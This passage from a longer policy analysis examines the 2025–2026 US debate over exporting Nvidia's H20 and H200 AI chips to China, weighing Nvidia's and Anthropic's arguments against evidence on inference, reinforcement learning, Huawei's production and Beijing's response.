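When BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. A chip that was poor at training therefore seemed to pose little risk. Reasoning models weakened that assumption. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better when they write more. A typical request to these models resembles the one in the second row above, with a short prompt and thousands of generated tokens. A company with more inference capacity can therefore get better answers from the same model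 as well as serve more customers.

Reinforcement learning made inference part of training too, because the model must attempt each problem many times before the developer can reward its correct answers. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is ordinary inference. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements of rollouts taking about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for each training step. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the share passed 95% when the model could write 32,000 tokens or more.

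Generation takes a smaller share of training time for agents, which work in many steps and receive new information after each one. In *RollArt*, a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed an 8-billion-parameter model as it learned to fix software. Generation took 54% of the time, weight updates 23%, and preparing the software environments 15%. An agent also has to reread a growing history at each turn, and this work, called prefill, runs better on a faster processor. The later move to agents therefore took away some of the value the H20 had gained from the move to reasoning models.

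Chinese engineers responded by dividing the work between chips. Gao and colleagues compared three sets of chips of roughly equal cost for the rollouts: 208 H20s, 72 H800s, and a mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s. The H800 calculates and reads memory as fast as the H100 but has slower links to other chips. The H20s alone were the slowest. The mix finished each training step 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800s alone, because the system sent math and some games to the H20s and kept the prompt-heavy tasks on the H800s. An H20 was therefore worth most to companies that already had faster chips, including the largest Chinese developers.

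### How fast the H20 was in use

Supporters of a ban often said that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The figure comes from the SemiAnalysis article, which appeared before the chip entered mass production, and it almost exactly matches the difference in memory bandwidth between the two chips. Later measurements by engineers who ran large models on H20s were less favorable.

In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared H20s with H800s at market rents of $1.85 and $5.28 an hour. Per dollar, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many rollout tokens, while the H800 processed 3.12 times as many tokens in training. Because the H800 cost 2.85 times as much to rent, one H20 generated about 95% as many rollout tokens as one H800, so the H20's advantage in rollouts came from its lower price.

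Gao and colleagues ran the same mathematics task on six H20s and on two H800s, which again cost about the same. The H20s finished in 49% to 79% of the time the H800s took. But with three H20s for every H800, each H20 ran at only 42% to 68% of an H800's speed, assuming the work divided evenly. On a many-turn game, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

The gap widens when many users share each machine. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 for the Chinese payments company Ant Group and got 16,500 input tokens and 5,700 output tokens per second from a server with eight H20s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported 52,300 and 22,300 from a server with eight H100s, both more than three times the H20 figures. The comparison is rough, since the H100 test used twelve servers and shorter prompts. But Zhang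 and colleagues also found that the H20 ran short of arithmetic capacity under load. When they raised the number of requests on each chip from 32 to 48, each chip's output rose by only 6%.

In August 2026, the H20 still did well against much newer hardware when serving a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reported 271 tokens a second on a later version of the H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory, and 383.7 on the B300, a top Nvidia chip of the following generation. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although its peak processing speed is about 46 times as high for the number formats used in each test. The article described H20s as "widely deployed".

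The H20 beats the H100 at inference only when each chip serves few users at once and generates long answers. But Chinese companies could not legally buy an H100 in 2025, so the more relevant comparison was between the H20 and the best chip they could get from Huawei.

### "The H20 Problem" and the strongest reply

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, made the most detailed public case for a ban in *The H20 Problem*, published in April 2025. The paper starts from a press report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. At about $12,000 each, that is 1.33 million chips, which would have more than doubled the number in China. IFP estimated that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance and that Huawei had parts for only around a million.

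IFP called the order for 1.33 million H20s more than six times the size of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, then the world's largest data centre, with 200,000 chips. But Colossus used H100s, as IFP acknowledged in a footnote. The order equalled about 200,000 H100s in processing speed and about 1.6 million in memory bandwidth, so it matched one Colossus for training and up to eight for generating text.

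The H20 was legal under the limits on individual chips, so IFP relied on a separate rule about how buyers use them. BIS prohibits unlicensed exports of many ordinary chips for a supercomputer in China. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit in about 15,300 cubic feet. To stay within the rule, the three buyers would have had to split their order into roughly 500 separate clusters, which no company building for efficiency would do.

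The calculation uses the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened format that AI developers use in place of full 32-bit numbers. At the chip's full 32-bit speed, which IFP also lists, the limit is about 4,500 chips and the buyers would have needed around 300 clusters. That is still implausible, so the argument holds with the corrected figure.

The evidence of a past violation is weaker. IFP inferred from a page of Tencent's code that the company had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. It estimated that training the model on fewer than 2,700 chips would have taken four to nine months, which it considered too slow to be likely. But IFP acknowledged that the instructions on that page covered only fine-tuning, a much smaller job than the original training.

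Most replies to IFP repeated Nvidia's argument that a ban would help Huawei. The Center for Data Innovation's *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move* (2025) added that Chinese data centres were reportedly using only about 30% of their computing capacity, so losing the H20 would raise China's costs without stopping its AI development. If so much capacity was idle, it is hard to explain why three well-informed companies wanted to spend $16 billion on more chips. The average may include capacity that sits idle because it is in the wrong place or runs on chips that are hard to program. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* (March 2025) argued that even scattered capacity was becoming more useful, because inference, unlike training a large model, does not need one huge cluster. That makes H20s more valuable to China, but it also makes China's existing capacity more valuable,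 so a ban would have less effect.

Leicht set out a better reply in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, without fully endorsing it. American policy had aimed to hold back China's most advanced AI while largely leaving its general economic growth alone. Companies use inference chips mainly to run finished models in offices, factories and consumer products. Beijing would therefore see a ban on them as a sign that Washington had widened its aim, and might respond drastically. If the United States believes it is winning, it has good reason to avoid that risk.

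The argument depends on a clear division between building advanced models and using them, not on the H20 being a poor chip or Huawei being about to catch up. Reinforcement learning has blurred that division, because a chip that answers customers' questions during the day can generate training rollouts at night. Washington could not have let Chinese companies have over a million H20s to serve customers while preventing them from using the chips for reinforcement learning. Leicht's warning about Beijing's reaction is still a reason against a ban, but it has to be weighed against the ban's benefit.

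### The April licence requirement

Anthropic raised the issue before IFP did, telling the White House in a March submission that the H20 "can be used to train and run powerful models", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The chip's specifications support the claim about running models much better than the one about training them, unless training includes rollouts.

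On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Five days later it said that the requirement would last indefinitely. The bandwidth test closed the gap that Nvidia had designed the chip to fit. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In a note added to its paper, IFP treated this as confirmation that the exports violated the supercomputer rule. But according to Nvidia's disclosure, the government had cited only a risk and had not said that anyone had broken the rule.

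Nvidia estimated in April that its charge would be up to $5.5 billion, and in May it recorded $4.5 billion. The charge covered chips and materials but not the sales Nvidia would have made later.

### The July reversal

In mid-July Nvidia said that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Officials gave several reasons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", The Hill reported. David Sacks said that leaving the whole Chinese market to Huawei would be "a huge subsidy for their R&D", according to Consensus Drift's *Does the Trump Administration's H20 Decision Hold Water?*

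Lutnick also linked the decision to a trade agreement in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China* asked whether the United States was trading an advantage in AI for access to those materials. If trade was the main reason, officials could have agreed with every technical argument against exporting the H20 and still have allowed it.

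The H20's rank as Nvidia's fourth-best chip is a poor measure of its value in China, where the better three were not for sale. Lutnick made a more relevant comparison when he said that Washington should stay "one step ahead" of what China could build. But a chip that is a step ahead of Huawei's gives Chinese buyers something they could not otherwise have, and the larger the step, the more it attracts and helps them. Lutnick also said that the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own" chips. The article in The Hill objected to this part of his reasoning, calling it a false premise that China did not fundamentally need American chips.

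John Moolenaar of the House's China committee condemned the decision, warning that the chips could help China strengthen its military and suppress its citizens. On 23 July, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Anthropic urged the administration to keep the controls. It said that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth and that exports would make up for China's "otherwise major shortage of AI chips". Allowing them, it argued, would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance". It also denied that American sales would turn the Communist Party away from its goal of self-reliance.

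This argument was more careful than the one about the H100, because Anthropic compared the H20 with chips that Chinese companies could buy at home and focused on the H20's strongest specification. In a letter that summer, twenty national security experts returned to the broader claim that the H20 "outperforms even the H100" at inference, according to *20 national security experts urge Trump administration to restrict Nvidia H20 sales*. They also said that the sales could support China's military, worsen the US chip shortage and weaken export controls generally.

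### The 15% agreement

In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales in China to get export licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *Debatable China chip curbs*. President Trump said he had first asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated him down. He called the H20 "obsolete". The Center for Data Innovation had reported that Nvidia expected $15 billion in revenue from China in the second half of 2025, which would have given the government $2.25 billion. The government received far less because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip.

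Critics raised two legal objections. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application. The companies agreed to pay in order to get licences, without which the sales were illegal, though the administration could argue that their agreement meant the payments were neither a tax nor a fee.

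The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* strengthens the constitutional objection. The government had been charging exporters 0.125% of the value of their cargo to pay for harbour maintenance, and argued that this was a fee for a service, which the Constitution allows. The court disagreed because the charge depended on the cargo's value rather than on how much the exporter used the harbour. A payment of 15% of revenue has the same defect, and the government was not offering Nvidia any service in return.

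A court could rule on these objections only if someone with a right to sue did so, and the companies had little reason to sue a government whose licences they needed. Nvidia told investors at the end of August that the government had not published a regulation setting out the arrangement, and that a demand for a share of Nvidia's revenue could expose the company to litigation.

The payment was also difficult to justify as security policy. It did not reduce any danger that H20s posed in China, and if the chips were harmless, there was no security reason to require a licence. The payment also slightly weakened the economic case for exports, because supporters had said that Chinese revenue would pay for American research and the government was now taking some of that revenue. In December, ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) made the same criticism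 of the 25% charge on the H200, although the think tank supported the sales.

A contributor to Semafor's article thought both sides had good arguments but objected to the government deciding "case by case, chip by chip". The contributor wanted published limits that officials would review as technology advanced. The 2023 rule was such a system, but BIS did not add memory bandwidth to its general thresholds during the dispute.

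### What the decisions reveal about influence

Anthropic asked for controls on the H20 in March, and the government imposed them in April. Nvidia campaigned against them, and the government reversed them in July. This timing alone does not show that either company brought about the decision it wanted, and other evidence makes the April decision especially hard to attribute. IFP cited reports that officials already had rules covering the H20 ready to issue. IFP published its own paper only after the government had written to Nvidia, so the paper cannot have caused the restriction. Officials justified the restriction by citing the risk of a Chinese supercomputer, which was not the reason Anthropic had emphasised.

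On 9 April, the day the government notified Nvidia that it was restricting the H20, NPR reported that the administration had backed off the restriction after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. The report, which IFP cites, would have led readers to believe that Nvidia had won.

The evidence of Nvidia's influence is more direct for the summer. Sacks and Lutnick defended the reversal with versions of Huang's argument about Huawei and the American technology stack, and by Trump's account Huang personally bargained over the government's share. This shows that Nvidia had access to the president and some say over the terms, but not that its arguments decided the matter, since the administration was also negotiating with China over magnets and Sacks already held similar views.

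No comparable evidence connects Anthropic to the April decision, and the administration rejected Anthropic's position on the H20 in July and on the H200 in December. By then the debate was no longer limited to weakened chips. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and more memory bandwidth.

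## Do chip sales keep China dependent on American technology?

By the end of 2025 both sides agreed that Chinese companies wanted better American chips, but they disagreed about how buying them would affect China. Huang expected customers who could buy from Nvidia to keep writing software for its chips, which would leave Huawei a smaller market and give the United States some influence. Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that Beijing would use American chips to cover a shortage while it built an industry to replace them.

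Chhabra took up the word "addicted", which Howard Lutnick had used in July to defend the H20 sales. He cited "dual circulation", a Chinese economic strategy of relying less on imports while making other countries rely more on Chinese exports. He said Beijing would accept only other countries' addiction to Chinese technology and the Chinese market. He argued that American chips would give China "breathing room" until its own companies were strong enough to push out foreign competitors, as he thought American technology had done in 5G mobile networks.

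Huawei's history in telecoms gives some support to each side. The company bought American chips for years while it grew into the world's largest maker of network equipment, as Chhabra's account would suggest. But those purchases also made it dependent, which gave Washington power over it. When Washington cut off its chip supply in 2019 and 2020, Huawei's phone business collapsed, and its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. Using that power also gives the customer a strong reason to end its dependence, and in 2023 Huawei brought out a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

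### What the two views predict

| | If sales preserve dependence | If sales only fill a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Pushes domestic chips less when American supply is reliable | Pushes domestic chips whatever Washington allows |
| Chinese buyers | Keep most of their work on Nvidia chips | Use Nvidia chips where Chinese ones fall short and move the rest |
| Chinese chipmakers | Sell less when Nvidia returns | Sell all they can make, with or without Nvidia |

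The last row can be put as a formula. If Chinese buyers want N chips, import M and treat the two kinds as substitutes, Chinese chipmakers sell

domestic sales = the smaller of K and N − M

where K is the number they can make. Suppose buyers want 3 million chips and Chinese factories can make 1 million. The first 2 million imports then cost Huawei no sales at all, and Anthropic is right that they simply add to China's supply. If buyers want only 1.5 million and import 1 million, Chinese factories sell half of what they could make, and Nvidia is right that its presence holds them back.

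Imports can also hurt Huawei in ways the formula leaves out. They lower the price Huawei can charge and make customers less willing to sign the long contracts that pay for new factories, so K may grow more slowly. This is the most defensible version of Huang's argument, and the effect takes years.

### Beijing's response to the H20

China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the United States restricted AI chips. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion. The third, in 2024, had 344 billion, slightly more than the first two together. The first two funds suggest that American controls did not create the drive for self-reliance, but the size of the third is consistent with Huang's claim that the controls strengthened it.

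In April 2025, about two weeks after the H20 restriction, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China was short of "basic theory and key core technologies" in AI and needed to face up to the gap, according to Chhabra. Beijing did not relax when Washington lifted the restriction in July.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of controlling the chip or taking data from it. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D,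 another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips.

The Financial Times also reported that senior Chinese officials found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting, and that this contributed to the guidance. If so, an American official weakened the policy by announcing its purpose. But the insult does not explain why the campaign later extended to a second chip and then to a whole class of data centers. The security concern had some basis, since American legislators were proposing tracking features, though it also suited a government that wanted companies to buy from Huawei.

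The effect on Nvidia was severe. Fortune (2025) reported that the company made no H20 sales to China in the quarter ending in July, although some customers there had received licences. H20 sales were about $50 million the next quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call. That was less than 0.1% of the $57 billion in total revenue that Nvidia (2025) reported, and about 1% of H20 sales in the quarter before the restriction took full effect. If the US government had taken its 15% share, it would have received about $7.5 million. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, without saying how much each had contributed.

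### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Officials' and journalists' estimates of Huawei's 2025 production are closer than they look because they count chips that contain different numbers of processors. In February, the Financial Times reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 Ascend 910C chips and 300,000 of the older 910B that year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee in June that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips. A 910C contains two processors and a 910B contains one, so Huawei's plan required 500,000 processors, while Kessler's ceiling would come to 400,000 if every chip were a 910C.

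By either count, the output was small compared with Chinese demand. At 780 trillion operations a second each, 200,000 Ascend 910Cs have about four-fifths of the combined processing speed of the 1.33 million H20s that three Chinese companies reportedly ordered in early 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, though the company had reason to seem strong.

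Anthropic's evidence on the quality of Huawei's chips was partly out of date. Its April 2025 comment put the yield of Huawei's 910B, the share of chips made without defects, at about 20%. But the *Financial Times* had reported in February that the yield for Huawei's latest chips was close to 40%, twice what it had been a year before. That is still low for a commercial chip, but doubling the yield lets a factory produce twice as many working chips with the same machines. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more modest about the company's chips than either side in Washington, telling the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its chips were a generation behind American ones.

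Memory set a second limit. A 910C carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a manufacturer makes by piling memory chips on top of one another and wiring them together vertically. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of it, and the United States banned its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei's production therefore depends on whichever runs out first:

number of 910Cs = the smaller of (processors ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

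SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, might produce about 2 million memory stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, no matter how many processors Huawei had. Making 600,000 would take 4.8 million stacks, and most of them would have to be foreign memory bought before the ban or smuggled in since.

In a December letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei's leading AI chips contained components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. This complicates the argument on both sides. Huang presented Huawei's early growth as proof that China could replace Nvidia, but that growth drew on a stock of foreign parts that will run out. It also came partly from gaps in the controls, so Huawei's output would be weak evidence of how well a strict ban would work.

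Anthropic's case is stronger for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Chhabra called the equipment "our most durable leverage" because China can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, whereas a full set of equipment lets it produce chips for years and is very hard to copy. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no one can make advanced chips without equipment from the United States and its allies. Huang's objection also applies to equipment, because a ban gives Chinese equipment makers a protected market, but it is weaker as long as they are further behind than Chinese chipmakers.

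### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

The best-known figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, a fall from 95% to 50% and then to zero, all came from Huang, who never published a method. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated the share at about 66% in 2024, two years after the first controls. As a rough check, the table below shows Nvidia's sales in China for each quarter, multiplied by four, against Huang's figure of $50 billion for the whole market.

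| Quarter | Chip | Sales to China | Share of a $50 billion market |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | 37% |
| May to July 2025 | H20 | None | 0% |
| August to October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | 0.4% |
| August to October 2026 | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion | 19% |

The first figure would be 57% if it included the $2.5 billion of H20s that the restriction stopped Nvidia from shipping, so Huang's 50% for early 2025 and zero for that autumn are about right as measures of current sales. But sales are a poor measure of dependence. A company that buys nothing this year may still run most of its work on Nvidia chips it bought in the previous three years, using software written for them. On the other hand, Nvidia's recovery to perhaps 19% in 2026 (less if the market had grown) did not mean Chinese buyers had given up on Huawei, because Beijing was deciding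 how many Nvidia chips they could have.

Nvidia's share stayed near zero in the months after Washington reopened the market. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* quotes Huang as saying that US policy had "largely backfired". US policy did cause the drop in the spring of 2025, but by that autumn Nvidia had licences and few orders, so Beijing was at least as responsible as Washington for the zero share Huang described.

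### What Chinese developers have said

Chinese developers have said openly that they are short of chips. Anthropic pointed out in April 2025 that DeepSeek had called chip restrictions its main constraint. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model's knowledge of the world lagged behind that of the best American models because the company had used less computing power to train it. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

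These statements support Anthropic's view that chips were what China lacked. They also show that selling China chips for inference would have helped with training, by freeing better chips that were being used to serve customers. The speakers had some interest in complaining about a shortage, since it excuses a weaker model and puts pressure on Beijing to allow imports. But DeepSeek was admitting a weakness in its own product, which is more credible than a boast.

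The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. Clark (2025) noted in written answers to the House that DeepSeek had trained its earlier V3 model on Nvidia H800s that it probably obtained before the October 2023 controls.

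This split is to be expected, given how much work it takes to leave CUDA. Running a finished model requires a limited set of routines, which engineers can rewrite in weeks or months. Training requires many more, and they must work without error across thousands of linked chips. Huang could fairly say that Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia for the hardest part of their work. But that dependence had lasted through almost three years of controls, which suggests that a ban does not end this kind of dependence as quickly as he feared.

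### The H200 decision

The H200 was a better test of both theories than the H20. It is an ordinary Nvidia product with the same processing speed as the H100 and faster memory, so Chinese buyers had no reason to reject it as a chip with reduced performance.

In his testimony, Chhabra praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China and urged it to refuse "H200-class chips" from any manufacturer. He compared relaxing the controls to the Clinton administration's decision to admit China to the World Trade Organization, which he considered strategic folly. He also argued that critics should ask how close China would have come without the controls, rather than whether the controls had been perfect. He was right about this, but his testimony included no estimate of how close China would have come.

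On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. The Justice Department announced a case the same day against a smuggling ring that had dealt in H200s, according to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*. Huang wanted to sell China chips as advanced as the government would allow. "We should offer the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market," he said that month, as The Next Web later reported, though he thought American companies should get the best chips first. He was now asking to sell stronger chips than the H20, which David Sacks had defended as a weak chip just good enough to compete with Huawei.

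The government changed how it collected its share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia would bring the chips into the United States for a security inspection before sending them to China. Stocktwits' *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* (2025) explains that this let officials treat the 25% share as an import tariff and avoid the laws against taxing exports. A court might still consider whether a tariff on chips imported only to be re-exported amounts to an export tax.

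On 20 January 2026, a week after BIS published its new licensing policy, Amodei called the decision "crazy" at the World Economic Forum in Davos and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison conveys how powerful he expected AI to become, but it is a poor guide to policy. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an H200 has civilian uses, such as running a shopping assistant, though it can also help to train a military model. China can also buy slightly worse chips at home, so the value of the H200s to China depends on how many more chips it has because of the sale.

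Huang consistently argued in terms of the market. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Stocktwits reported that he had also argued China's military would avoid American chips because it would not trust them. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his larger argument. If China's military refuses to depend on a supplier that Washington controls, the country's economic planners also have reason to avoid that dependence in the data centres that run its banks and factories.

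### How many H200s reached China

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and licensed the first small quantities in February. Beijing then held back most of the chips. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors for inference where possible. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report of 6 November, says that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each in recent months and that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

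The same report put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000, citing two people familiar with the matter. Their combined processing speed is over a quarter more than that of all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips were confined to Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

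The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, and 600,000 would have cost $18 billion. Nvidia might have recorded some sales in other quarters, or shipped chips that customers had not yet paid for. But it had reported only small quantities in its August filing, and nobody has publicly explained the difference. Eighty thousand is the safer estimate of Nvidia's sales that quarter, and the number that entered mainland China could be lower.

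On 17 November Kress confirmed to analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," as quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Hopper is the generation that includes the H200. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned five days earlier over a scandal involving China, and the US government had issued new export rules the day before the call. Either may have influenced Nvidia, as may Beijing's refusal to admit chips the company had already sent. Nvidia could easily afford to stop. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter, and in August it had told investors to expect no such sales from China.

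Kress's statement did not cover Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards. Reuters had reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Those orders may not have led to deliveries, and Beijing had blocked a similar card the year before. Still, they are the best evidence that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's products, since the companies could have bought from Huawei instead if it had had enough good chips to sell.

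Prices also suggest strong Chinese demand for Nvidia chips. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A university paid less, at 437,350 yuan each for two H200 cards, according to a procurement record of 21 October reported in EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The higher figure was an asking price in an unofficial market, but if actual prices were anywhere near it, buyers wanted far more Nvidia chips than they could get.

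### What the H200 episode settles

Anthropic was right about the Chinese government. Beijing did not relax its own policy in response to the largest relaxation of the US controls since 2022. It admitted American chips for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and reserved as much inference as it could for domestic suppliers. Chhabra had predicted almost exactly this use of American technology. Because Beijing was rationing the sales, they could not have created much dependence, whatever Washington charged for them.

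Nvidia was right about Chinese companies, which were still willing to pay high prices for its chips after a year of official discouragement. Beijing's behaviour also lends some support to Huang's view that easy access to Nvidia chips would hold back China's own industry, since Chinese officials seem to have believed the same. If imports merely filled a gap and did Chinese chipmakers no harm, a government short of computing power should have welcomed all 600,000 chips. Instead it held them in Hong Kong and accepted slower progress in AI, most likely to guarantee Huawei a market.

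They may also have adopted the policy because they feared another sudden cut-off, since Washington had reversed itself on the H20 within four months.

Chip sales may create the dependence Huang describes, but his policy may still fail because the Chinese government understands this too. His remaining argument is that Beijing might have found it politically harder to force companies off a supplier they liked if the United States had never restricted AI chips. In early December 2026, he was still warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, and Amodei still opposed selling China either powerful chips or the tools to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei already had a protected market by then, in large part because of Beijing's own actions.

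The outcome is also awkward for Anthropic, which had warned that H200 sales would be a historic mistake. China turned down most of the chips Anthropic said it needed, so sales were small and any harm was limited. That does not make the warning unreasonable, since nobody could count on Beijing to refuse, and a later shortage might change its mind.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

In late 2026, Chinese developers were close behind the makers of the best AI models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American model with downloadable weights, from Amazon, was about six months behind. Epoch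 AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap on cybersecurity tasks in October.

After four years of export controls, China was a few months behind. That gap doesn't settle whether the controls worked, because nobody can observe how China would have done with unlimited American chips. Critics can cite the small gap as evidence that the controls failed, while supporters can reply that China might otherwise have been level or ahead.

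The measurements also compare downloadable models with closed ones, which only roughly corresponds to comparing Chinese models with American ones. They leave out the stronger models that American companies had built but not released. Benchmarks can also overstate a trailing developer's abilities if it trains its model for the tests or to imitate a better model's answers. Chhabra accused Chinese developers of the second practice, called distillation, which narrows the gap in results without any change in the supply of chips.

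The formula drawn earlier from Amodei's scaling argument can also be used to calculate the lead in computing power that a delay implies. With the same twelvefold yearly growth for a Chinese developer, a three-month delay implies a lead of only about 1.9 times, and a delay of six and a half months implies about 3.8 times. Yet Chhabra's figures implied an American advantage in newly made chips of around 400 to one. Chinese developers evidently had other ways to keep up. They were still using older Nvidia chips and could rent computing power abroad. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that smugglers had also brought in restricted chips amounting to more than 1.5 gigawatts. In addition, American companies spread their chips across several competing developers and many customers.

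A model's score does not show what hardware its developer needed. A Chinese model three months behind the frontier is evidence of dependence on American technology if its developer trained it on Nvidia chips, which would support Huang. If the developer used Huawei chips, the same model is evidence of independence and would suggest that Huang's warning had already come true.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

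The most useful evidence would be a record, over several years, of which chips were used to train and run each leading Chinese model. Developers sometimes publish this information, as DeepSeek did for V3, but those using smuggled chips have good reason not to. If most of the best Chinese models in 2027 are still trained on Nvidia hardware, dependence will have persisted despite both American and Chinese controls. If developers switch to Huawei's chips for training soon after Huawei can make enough of them, limited supply will have been a bigger obstacle to switching than CUDA.

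Huawei's order book would show whether imports displace domestic chips. If Huawei had unsold chips in the months when H20s or H200s were arriving, that would support Nvidia's position, because imports would have taken customers from a Chinese supplier with spare capacity. A waiting list in those months would support Anthropic's. The figures need to be for comparable chips, since a waiting list for the 910C proves little if older models are going unsold.

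Washington closed the market in April 2025, opened it in July, and opened it wider in December. If American restrictions drive Chinese self-reliance, investment in Chinese chip factories and orders for Chinese chipmaking tools should have risen faster after the closing than after the openings. But the effect would be hard to isolate, because factories take years to plan and Beijing was changing its own rules at the same time. Beijing's treatment of the chips in Hong Kong would be clearer evidence. If it lets them in when Chinese output falls short and shuts them out again as Huawei's production grows, it is using American chips to fill a gap in supply, as Chhabra said it would.

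## Chip smuggling and the evidence for it

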